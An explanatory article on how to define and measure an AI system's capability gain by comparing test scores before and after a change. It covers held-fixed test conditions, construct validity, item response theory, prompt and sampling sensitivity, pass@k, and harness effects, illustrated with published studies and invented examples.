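# Defining and measuring a capability gain: comparing an AI system before and after a change

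## What is compared before and after a change

A capability gain is an improvement in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators infer it from test scores because they cannot observe it directly. They test the system, make a change, repeat the same test with everything else kept the same, and compare the scores. The change may be a new version of the model (the trained network that produces the answers), more training, or an addition such as a search tool or better instructions.

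Developers run these comparisons to decide whether to keep a change, and researchers run them to show that a new method beats an old one. Lawmakers have started to rely on capability tests too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, point out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act include benchmarks, which are widely shared tests. Psychologists and education researchers faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to measure how much a pupil had learned between two exams.

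### Systems, tests and scores

A test is a set of items, and an item is one question or task. Terms vary between guides. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls the set an "evaluation" and a single attempt at an item a "trial". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an item a "task". A separate word for an attempt is useful because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same system can pass an item on one trial and fail it on the next. According to the Network's guide, some of this variation remains even when the tester sets the randomness to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

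A score is the number that comes from marking the trials and combining the marks. In the simplest case, each item gets one trial and the score is the percentage of items answered correctly.

Testers usually test a model together with a harness, the software that writes the prompt around each item, gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs the loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. Anthropic distinguishes the "agent harness", which lets the model act, from the "evaluation harness", which supplies the items, records the steps and grades the outcome. The company adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the agent harness and the model together. So "the system" in a capability claim generally means more than the model. Carro and colleagues describe the system by the fixed attributes that identify it, such as version, architecture and any fine-tuning, and by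 its operational context, which includes the settings, the tools, the computing budget and how the tester accesses the model.

The baseline is the system before the change, or that system's score. Carro and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any reference point in a comparison. A baseline in this looser sense can take a lot of work to produce. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares its small language model with an earlier one, OLMo 2 1B, on an average over ten tasks. The OLMo 2 report gave no results for five of the tasks, so the researchers ran the older model themselves, using the same fixed version of the harness as for their own. They could check their rerun against the comparable figures that the report did give, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they got exactly the published 26.9.

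### The gain as a difference

With those words in place, the definition is short:

G = S(after, c) − S(before, c)

S is the score of a system under conditions c, where c is everything about the test other than the change itself: the items, the wording of the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts, the time or text allowance, and the marking rule. The definition requires c to be the same in both terms.

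Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, similarly write a score as the output of a procedure with five inputs, plus a noise term. The inputs are the set of items, the prompting, the method by which the model picks its next word, the rule for reading and marking answers, and the model. All but the model belong to c. The formula is a reminder that a score mixes the model's behaviour with the tester's choices, and they don't offer it as a way to estimate anything.

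Those choices can change the gain as well as the score. *No Second Run* (2026) tracks checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training, on a programming test called HumanEval. The same checkpoint got different scores under different test protocols, and the ranking of the protocols by score changed during training. Suppose protocol P gives the higher score at an early checkpoint and protocol Q gives the higher score at a later one. The gain between those two checkpoints is then larger under Q than under P, so a reported gain is incomplete without its c.

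What belongs to the system and what belongs to c depends on the change under study. If the change is more training, the tools belong to c, and both checkpoints get the same ones. If the change is a tool, that tool is part of the system, and the model's trained weights must stay the same.

### Versions, checkpoints and tools

Most public claims of progress compare two released versions. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart from a Chinese technology news site, gives overall ratings from Arena, a website that turns users' blind votes between anonymous models into a rating. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was rated 1502 ± 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was rated 1502 ± 8, so G is zero on that scale. On Arena's separate chart for web front-end work, OpenAI's GPT Sol 6.2 was rated 1755 ± 14, 10 points higher than version 6.1 at 1745 ± 9.

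These ratings fit the formula only loosely. Arena's users bring their own questions, so the older and newer versions did not answer the same fixed set. IT之家 also cautions that the ratings reflect what users prefer rather than absolute ability. In addition, a version number covers every change the developer made between releases, and outsiders often can't tell what those changes were.

Comparing two checkpoints gives the evaluator more control. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu took a partly trained model, trained it on a further 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran sixteen tests before and after. Fifteen scores rose. MMLU, for example, rose 5.78 points, from 60.43 to 66.21. The exception was BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

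Most of the 22-point drop in BBH score after the extra training had little to do with the model's reasoning. On the 5,545 BBH items with a fixed set of permitted answers, the later checkpoint opened with the correct answer 69% of the time, against 50% for the earlier one. But it then kept writing, and the marking software, which required the answer alone, accepted only 37% of those correct openings. Li and colleagues found the cause in a flaw in the training code: the model saw the marker that ends each document but was never trained to predict it. When they repeated the training on the same data with only that flaw fixed, the BBH score was 66.44.

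A training run produces many checkpoints, and the measured gain depends on which two are compared. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for a long series of checkpoints on a test of how-to instructions. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rises from 0.09 at training step 9,000 to 10.43 at step 928,646. The one-billion-parameter version scores 1.59 at the end of the main training stage, 6.39 after a middle stage and 5.96 after the last. The finished small model therefore shows a gain of 4.37 points if the baseline is the end of the main stage, but a loss of 0.43 if the baseline is the end of the middle stage.

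Developers also monitor such series during training. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes testing checkpoints of a Polish model at set intervals in Polish and English, and reports that a falling score typically indicated a problem in the data and seldom recovered.

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run differs from a model trained to completion on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with copies taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. The mid-run copies consistently did worse. A training run normally follows a schedule that makes smaller and smaller updates to the model towards the end, and the copies had not reached that part. Some of the improvement from a mid-run checkpoint to the final model may therefore come from completing the schedule rather than from the additional text.

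The remaining kind of comparison keeps the model the same and changes what surrounds it. *TopoBench* (2026) reports one such comparison on 50 hard instances of Bridges, a puzzle about joining islands. The model solved 40% of them without tools. With one tool for making moves and another for displaying the board, it solved 26%, so the gain from the tools was −14 points, even though the share of boards in a valid state rose from 50% to 96%. According to the researchers, working through the tools created problems of its own, because the model backtracked repeatedly and had to read an ever longer record of past moves. With a third tool, which supplied the puzzle's constraints as ready-made numbers, the model solved 42%, one more puzzle than it had solved without tools.

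*PRIOR* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 6,431 questions. In one condition, the model could zoom into images and run code, up to eight times per question. For the other, the researchers removed the tool descriptions and kept the questions, settings and marking the same. A question counts in both conditions even if the model had tools and answered without using them. The subtraction therefore measures the effect of having tools available, which may be quite different from the effect of using them.

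Adding a tool without changing anything else is hard, because the model has to be told that the tool exists. The tests in *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) use the same task instruction with and without tools, but add a neutral sentence announcing the tools when they are available. The two conditions seem about as close to identical as a tool comparison allows.

Sometimes two things change at once. If developers train a model to use a tool and then test it with the tool, a higher score could come from the model, the tool, or the model's better handling of the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests each checkpoint with and without the tool, and uses the change in the tool-free score to estimate how much the model itself improved. As a check, the researchers trained other copies for the same 200 steps without any tool, and these reached about the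 same tool-free accuracy. They call the tool-free score a practical reference and don't claim that it perfectly isolates the model's own ability.

### An invented example

All the real cases above have complications, so a made-up one is easier to reason about. Every number in this table is invented. A system takes a 200-item test, split into two parts of 100 items each. Its developer then changes something, and the system takes the test again.

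| | Part A | Part B | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Right before the change | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Right after the change | 70 | 64 | 134 |
| Right both times | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| Gained (wrong before, right after) | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Lost (right before, wrong after) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Wrong both times | 28 | 26 | 54 |
| Gain in percentage points | +20 | −6 | +7 |

The developer announces that the score went from 60% to 67%. This is accurate but incomplete. The score was 120 of 200 before the change and 134 of 200 after it, so G is 7 percentage points.

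A table of before-and-after scores doesn't show whether both tests ran under the same conditions. The second test may have used a newer release of the harness or allowed longer answers.

The net gain of 14 items (26 gained and 12 lost) could be due to chance, since even an unchanged system might get some items wrong on a second run that it got right on the first. Judging this also requires knowing what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The developer's announcement could refer to either.

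A seven-point gain might be large or small, depending on how hard the remaining items are and how much a point matters in practice.

The kind of improvement is also unclear. The system may now solve problems it could not solve before. It may more reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally, or it may only have learned to put its answers in the format the grader accepts.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. The developer's change is one possible cause, but it may have had several parts, and one of them could be training text that happened to contain some of the 200 items.

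The 7-point gain in the total score is the average of a 20-point rise in Part A and a 6-point fall in Part B, and the system now fails 12 items that it used to get right. Anthropic recommends separate "regression" tests for such losses, built from tasks that the system already handles and should keep handling nearly every time. Whether 7 points is a fair summary depends on why the two parts count equally, which the announcement does not explain.

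## What a score says about a capability

The developer in the invented example can truthfully announce a higher score, but saying that the system has become better at mathematics, or whatever subject the items cover, requires a further inference. The score measures performance, which is what the system did on these items under these conditions. A capability is what the system can reliably do when someone directs it to, including on items nobody has written yet.

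Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report test results as if they were capabilities. Users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and care little about any particular mathematics test. In psychology, a test has construct validity if its results reflect the thing, or "construct", that the tester wants to measure.

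*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) lists several signs of construct validity. The test's items appear to match the ability well, its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and it differs enough from tests of other abilities. The items should also resemble the system's real work. For example, if a system will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies into positive and negative, a good test of it contains many such reviews.

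Two tests of language models can agree without measuring the same skill, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns applied a standard statistical model from psychology to a large set of published scores, and the dominant factor behind them appeared to be a proxy for model size. Carro and colleagues warn of a simpler mistake, in which evaluators confuse the quality they want to measure with the metric they chose for it. Evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

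### Succeeding when the model "tries"

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a capability requires reliable success over a range of items. They reach it by repairing simpler definitions, such as one under which a model can do X if it has done X once. One success shows almost nothing, because even UNIFORM, an imagined program that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random, will answer any given question correctly on some run. For the same reason, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, needs careful reading when k is large.

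Whether someone reliably succeeds at a task depends on the conditions. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a badly lit room. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. We need the same distinction for language models, because a different prompt or a different method of picking the next word can change the same network's score. So perhaps a model can do X if it reliably does X under *some* conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with this idea.

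A correct answer doesn't by itself show that a model has a capability, because the model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by applying crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on items designed so that those rules would fail. GPT-4 had memorised much of a collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

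Their answer is a conditional analysis. A model can do X if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X, across items, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They call producing such output "trying", but the analysis doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions.

They also propose a test of whether a model is trying to do X. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters, and replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" doesn't. The model instructed to output 57 fails, since it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. A wrong answer can pass, because a model that adds badly is still trying to add. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and looks at the success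 rate on the rest, which is weak evidence if few outputs remain.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters for a gain. Let t be the share of items on which the model tries, s its success rate on those items, and u its success rate on the others. Then

score = t × s + (1 − t) × u

Suppose, with invented figures, that u is 0 and s is 80% both before and after a change, while t rises from 60% to 95%. The score rises from 48% to 76%, although the model is no better at the task when it tries. Harding and Sharadin classify familiar techniques by which of these quantities they affect. Putting worked examples in the prompt helps to raise t, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises s. Training a model on human preferences so that it refuses harmful requests mostly lowers t for those requests and leaves s unchanged, which is why a clever prompt can often bring the harmful behaviour back.

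Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying has limits. In translation, almost any change to the sentence matters, so the evaluator may have no harmless change to make. Behaviour alone also can't settle which explanation of an output is best, and they suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model. Training might also change a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, although most people would say the ability was gone. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest adding a requirement that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to X. Their analysis also treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, at a threshold of reliability that depends on the capability, while measuring a gain requires degrees.

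### Fair comparison

Harding and Sharadin argue that identical test conditions can make a comparison of two models' capabilities unfair, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. They would instead test each model under the conditions in which it does best, and they criticise HELM, a large evaluation framework, for giving all models the same prompts. The trying clause still rules out absurd prompts, such as one that contains the answer, because a model that repeats an answer from its prompt isn't trying to work it out.

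This appears to conflict with the formula for G, which holds the conditions c fixed. But G is the gain in performance under c, and Harding and Sharadin are after a different quantity:

gain in best performance = max S(after, ·) − max S(before, ·)

Each maximum runs over the conditions in which the model tries. If the new version differs only in suiting the standard prompt better, G is positive but the gain in best performance is zero. Best performance is closer to what people usually mean by capability, but it is much harder to measure. Nobody can search all conditions, so the best score found is only a lower bound on the maximum. An evaluator who searches harder for the new model than for the old one can find a gain that isn't there. Under either definition, the choice of prompts and harness can therefore change the measured gain.

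### A raw pretrained model as the baseline

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and answer questions. Comparing the base model with the post-trained model is a natural way to measure what post-training added.

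Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that such comparisons have a hidden flaw when the test measures reasoning. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, and a correct answer is only one kind of likely continuation. Textbooks also print wrong answers to explain common mistakes, so a base model may continue "Answer:" with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Marking software that reads only the "C" records an error, although the model wasn't offering C as its answer. The evaluator therefore doesn't know whether the model was attempting the task, a problem Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound.

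A simple logic example illustrates the problem. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the valid conclusion is "Sam made dinner." A model can produce this conclusion by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. Earlier research found mechanisms for both steps in language models. If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner," the same rule produces "Ann had lunch," which doesn't follow.

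Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form. Most of the models continued most prompts of both forms exactly as the copying rule predicts. A few did not, such as Gemma 3 1B, which produced the predicted fallacy much less often. But when the researchers read these models' outputs, they found inexact copies, with a changed tense or "had dinner" instead of "had lunch", and no sign that the models had detected the fallacy.

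These results also expose a weakness in Harding and Sharadin's test. A base model's output changes when the second premise changes, so the model passes the first half of the test for trying to reason validly. But a copying rule predicts both answers, which is evidence that the model isn't trying to reason validly. As Harding and Sharadin say, an evaluator needs items on which the competing explanations predict different outputs. The experiment included no post-trained models, so it can't show that post-training replaces copying with reasoning.

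Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores are useful for tracking development, because they often correlate with scores after post-training. But they object to treating the difference between the two scores as a measure of improved reasoning. A rise after post-training may come partly from better reasoning and partly from the model now attempting the questions, and the two scores alone aren't enough to work out the proportions. Putting worked examples in the base model's prompt might make it attempt the questions, but it may then merely imitate the examples' format or how often each answer occurs in them. One objection to their view is that developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, which blurs the line between the stages. Chan and colleagues reply that developers still don't deliberately exclude faulty reasoning from pretraining data, as they do from post-training data.

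Experiments by Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's score can rise substantially without any change to its weights. They recorded how internal activity differs between two versions of one model, or between two ways of prompting it, converted that difference into a form that fits another model, and added it to that model's activity as it ran. The base model Qwen1.5-7B went from 8.0% to 20.1% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, while the post-trained version scored 18.2% with a step-by-step prompt. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 61.1% to 71.3% on another mathematics test, where the post-trained version scored 67.8%. Balasubramanian and colleagues think the added signal mostly amplified ability the receiving model already had, rather than bringing in ability from the other model, because its success depended on what the receiving model had learned in pretraining. If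 they are right, the base models were capable of more than their ordinary scores indicated.

### The prime-number dispute

In a 2023 dispute, the same confusion made an ability seem to vanish. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

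Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. A system that always says "prime" scores 100% on a test of primes, 0% on a test of composites and 50% on an even mixture. On this account, the model's default answer had changed, and neither version had been checking whether the numbers were prime. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a change that mattered (from a prime to a composite number) left the output the same, so the model wasn't trying to recognise primes.

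Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the study to use equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June figure is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation predicts. The March figure is well above 50%, so the earlier version must have distinguished some primes from composites. The original 95-point fall was thus mostly due to the test, but a smaller fall remained. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute it partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to think step by step. This again describes what the model did without establishing what it could have done. The same study reported a decline on a coding task, which Harding and Sharadin attribute to the marking, because the model had made a superficial change to its code formatting that the check for success couldn't handle.

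### Three theories of what the answers measure

Even when a model attempts every item, someone has to decide how to infer a capability from its right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already made this decision, usually without stating it. They describe several options, most of them from human testing.

The oldest is classical test theory. An observed score is a true score plus an error:

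φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score θ, so the average score over repeated tests would converge on θ. In practice, for nearly all AI benchmarks, the evaluator averages over the items, weighting each equally.

Item response theory assumes a latent ability θ, an unobserved quantity that governs the probability of each right answer:

P(correct on item i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

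The function σ turns any number into a probability. A higher difficulty bᵢ lowers the chance of success on item i. The discrimination aᵢ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability, so an item with a large aᵢ separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply. Evaluators estimate these values from the answers of many systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, uses a similar idea.

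A third approach, cognitive diagnosis, estimates which skills a system has mastered instead of placing it on a single scale. The evaluator lists the skills needed for each item i. A system with all of them answers correctly with probability 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of a slip. A system that lacks at least one answers correctly with probability gᵢ, the chance of guessing correctly. In another version, any one of the listed skills is enough. More complex versions link the skills in a network, so that evidence about one affects the estimate of another.

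The theories can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. In an invented example, a test has five arithmetic items and five geometry items. The system gets all five arithmetic items and one geometry item right before a change, and two arithmetic items and four geometry items right afterwards. The arithmetic items discriminate weakly (a = 0.5) and the geometry items strongly (a = 2), all items have b = 0, and slips and guesses each have a probability of 20%.

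| Theory | Before | After | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score plus error | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No gain |
| Latent ability (best-fitting θ) | −0.34 | 0.57 | Gain of 0.91 |
| Separate skills | Arithmetic mastered | Geometry mastered | One skill gained, one lost |

The latent ability rises because each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a, so a geometry item has four times the weight of an arithmetic item. If all ten items had the same discrimination, equal totals would give equal abilities and this gain would disappear. Ten items are far too few for a real estimate, but a longer test wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the theories define "better" differently.

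Jo and Wilson applied these theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight tasks. The models ranked in much the same order by accuracy as by latent ability, so the choice of theory often makes little practical difference. The choice mattered more for estimates of separate skills. Adding "world knowledge" to the list of skills markedly raised the estimates of social reasoning, even though the answers were the same. Poor results on a film-recommendation task had previously counted only against social reasoning, but could now count against world knowledge.

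### What rephrasing does to a score

All these theories treat errors as random noise. Jo and Wilson think that this is a fair approximation for people and a bad one for language models, whose answers shift systematically with the wording of a question and with other features of the test. They add terms for these effects:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + εᵢ

Settings include how random the model's word choices are, and context includes any standing instructions. Adding more items doesn't average these terms out. A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, and the same people tend to write all of them, so their habits affect every item.

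To measure the phrasing term, Jo and Wilson compared scores on the original questions with averages over 20 rephrased versions of each question, some with the answer options in a different order. The original wording shifted accuracy by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On a rhyming task, it lowered the score of a Llama model and raised the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model. On a task about causes, Gemma 1B beat the larger Gemma 4B with the original wording but lost to it with the rephrased questions. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shifts were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. All these models are well behind the current frontier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

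Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single item varied by 10 to 50 points across phrasings. That figure is harder to interpret because they appear to have given the model each phrasing only once, with a high degree of randomness. A model with an even chance of getting an item right would show a spread of 50 points on their measure even if phrasing had no effect. The shifts in average accuracy are better evidence because they compare averages over many items.

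For a before-and-after comparison, the extra terms give

G = (θ after − θ before) + (s after − s before) + chance

with similar brackets for settings and context. Using the same wording both times removes the second bracket only if the wording affects both systems equally. In the rhyming task it did not: the original phrasing would overstate the Qwen model's lead over the Llama model. A model and its own retrained successor may have more in common than two unrelated models, but the experiment didn't test that. Averaging over several phrasings reduces the problem, on the assumption that the rephrased versions resemble the ways in which people really ask.

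### Capability as stable performance

Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as a measurable behaviour. A model has it if its average score over a stated range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The gain from post-training is then the average difference between the scores of the original and post-trained models over that range. Evaluators don't have to decide whether the model tried or what explains the score, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Jo and Wilson describe a related view among engineers, who see benchmarks as tools for quick decisions and accept some vagueness as long as scores correlate with later performance. Jo and Wilson object that even a quick decision assumes something about which variation is noise, and that people go on to quote the scores for other purposes.

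The operational definition makes the stated range part of the capability. It would count the partly trained Baidu model as having lost some reasoning capability only because the model kept writing after its correct answers on BBH and the marking rule rejected the extra text. The definition also counts some coincidental successes as capability. A model may still give a memorised answer after a small rewording of the question, and Harding and Sharadin note that it is unclear how much rewording would rule out memorisation.

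The measure also gives the same low score to a model that cannot do something and to one that can but doesn't under the range of prompts tested. Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish these cases by calling a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. Yet they describe a large post-training gain as an improvement that already-present behaviour can't explain. Their result for Qwen3-14B-Base is evidence against this, since steering made the base model outperform the post-trained one without further training.

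How much this matters depends on the decision. A company that will use a model with one fixed set of prompts can reasonably measure performance on those prompts alone, but a safety evaluator usually needs to test more widely. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. Tests of the deployed product before and after the filter was added would show the harmful capability falling to zero, even though the capabilities of the model behind the filter hadn't changed.

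## Keeping the conditions identical

If any of the conditions c changes between the two tests, its effect becomes part of the measured gain, and nobody can separate it out by looking at the two scores. These are the main conditions that evaluators have to hold fixed:

| Condition | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Leads the model to answer in a different way, or not to attempt the item |
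| Worked examples in the prompt | Show the expected format and method |
| Harness | Determines what the model sees and what it retains between steps |
| Tools | Let the model calculate, search or check, but lengthen the record it has to read |
| Token, time and money budgets | Cut off answers that might have been correct |
| Sampling settings | Change how random the model's word choices are |
| Number of attempts | Gives the model more chances on each item |
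| Machine resources | Can make a correct program crash or run out of time |
| Grading rule | Determines which outputs count as correct |

### How far a condition can move a score

Some of the largest measured effects of prompt wording come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500 under five different prompts, with no further training. The model scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 55.8% when "Math Problem" came before each question, and 61.6% and 63.2% with prompts from other research groups. It scored highest, at 68.8%, when each question came after a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text.

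Better formatting explains little of this 19-point difference. The marking software could extract an answer from 78.9% of responses under the default prompt and 84.1% under the placeholder text, a difference of about 5 points. Shao and colleagues also studied how the model wrote code in its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the score by 15.0 points, to about 64%. More frequent code can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always wrote code and kept its earlier success rate with code would score only 60.9%.

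The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can change a model's score. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects and tested eleven models. Yi-6b fell from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Llama2-13b-chat rose from 31.6% to 37.6%, so Yi-6b went from leading by almost 10 points to trailing by almost 5. On the full test, changing the option labels or the method of reading the model's choice moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. These models are old, and rewording had smaller effects in Jo and Wilson's small trial with GPT-4.1.

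Sampling settings matter most on short tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these settings and the random seed (the number software uses to generate its random choices) can move a score on AIME by 3 to 5 points in either direction. AIME is a school mathematics contest with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Part of this variation is run-to-run randomness.

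The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. If a system has a 40% chance of solving each item and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 40% but its pass@4 is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Reports also use avg@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, and maj@k, which checks only the most common answer among them. If a system attempts an item eight times and gives the right answer three times and five different wrong answers, its avg@8 on that item is 37.5%, but its pass@8 and maj@8 are both 100%. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers report pass@k for their newly trained model but give the baseline far fewer attempts.

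A token limit changes scores because an unfinished answer normally earns nothing. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. In 72 cases, the base model never solved a problem but left at least one attempt unfinished, and the trained version solved the problem at least once. The researchers examined the distinct problems among these cases and identified 25 decisive steps in the trained models' solutions. All 25 also appeared in the base models' attempts, which stated 17 of the steps without carrying them through and used the other 8 correctly but failed elsewhere. A longer limit might have turned some of those failures into successes.

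Results on coding tests depend on the machines that run the programs, since a correct program can fail if it runs out of memory or time. The hardware that runs the model can matter too. For tests graded by a language model, Tu and colleagues list small choices that can change results by as much as a reported gain, including how software splits a model across processors. Tools and grading rules can also have unintended effects, as with the puzzle tools in *TopoBench* and the marking rule for BBH.

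When another group repeats a test, several conditions usually change together. Tu and colleagues retested seven models trained with reinforcement learning, using the same marking software, one family of prompts and 32 attempts per problem. Of 14 published scores they compared with their own, eight were higher and six were lower. The largest discrepancy was for Open-RS3-1.5B, which scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME problems in its developers' report and 30.9% in the retest. These comparisons cover only the models after training. They show how much a score can differ between two careful groups, but a gain might differ less, because a stricter procedure could also lower the baseline.

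### When a prompt suits one system better

A condition can also help one system more than the other, as with the test protocols in *No Second Run*. In this invented example, a tester gives a system the same test before and after a change, under two prompts, P and Q.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Prompt Q | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| Effect of using Q instead of P | +18 | +1 | |

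Both gains are correct. The change adds 20 points for someone who uses prompt P and 3 points for someone who uses prompt Q. Perhaps Q contains advice, such as "check your units", that the old version needed and the new version follows even when the prompt omits it.

Comparing 40 with 61 measures neither gain. The 21-point difference is the 18-point effect of changing the prompt on the old version plus the 3-point gain under Q, or equally the 20-point gain under P plus the 1-point effect of changing the prompt on the new version. The opposite mismatch, comparing 58 with 60, gives a difference of only 2 points. The average of the two gains, 11.5 points, is the right figure for someone who uses each prompt half the time.

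Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. A tester who tries only one prompt can't detect it, even if they keep that prompt identical for both versions. The simplest check is to also run both versions under a second reasonable prompt, which takes four runs instead of two.

### The same settings or the same effort

Whether the developer in this example should report 20 or 3 depends on what "identical conditions" means. It can mean that both versions get the same settings, or that equal effort goes into finding the best settings for each. If P and Q are the only candidates, both versions do best with Q, so the gain under equal effort is 3.

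Giving both systems the same settings makes a comparison easy to check. If the tester changed nothing else, the change caused any difference beyond chance, at least under those settings. Nobody can bias the result by putting more effort into one system's settings. Identical settings are usually the better choice for comparing checkpoints or finding out which part of a training method works.

Shared settings can still favour one side, so Harding and Sharadin would test each model under its own best conditions. For example, a prompt that a developer spent months refining for the old version puts the new one at a disadvantage. Putting equal effort into tuning each model also suits some practical questions better. A company that will tune whichever system it buys wants to compare tuned systems, and a safety evaluator wants to know what a determined user could get a system to do.

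Effort is hard to measure, since ten prompts from the engineer who built a model aren't equivalent to ten from a stranger. Testers can equalise the visible part of it by allowing each system the same number of candidate prompts, hours of work and computing budget. They should also choose the prompts using items that aren't in the test. If they choose the best of twenty prompts by its score on the test itself, that score will overstate how good the prompt is, because it is partly due to luck. If only the new system gets twenty tries, that luck will look like a capability gain.

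### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the same model got two very different scores on the same test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the system has to work out by acting. The score depends on how many actions the system uses compared with people, so it can finish a game and still lose marks. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness. Both scores come from the restricted set of games that ARC Prize calls Semi-Private.

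The harnesses differ in what the model can retain as it plays. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

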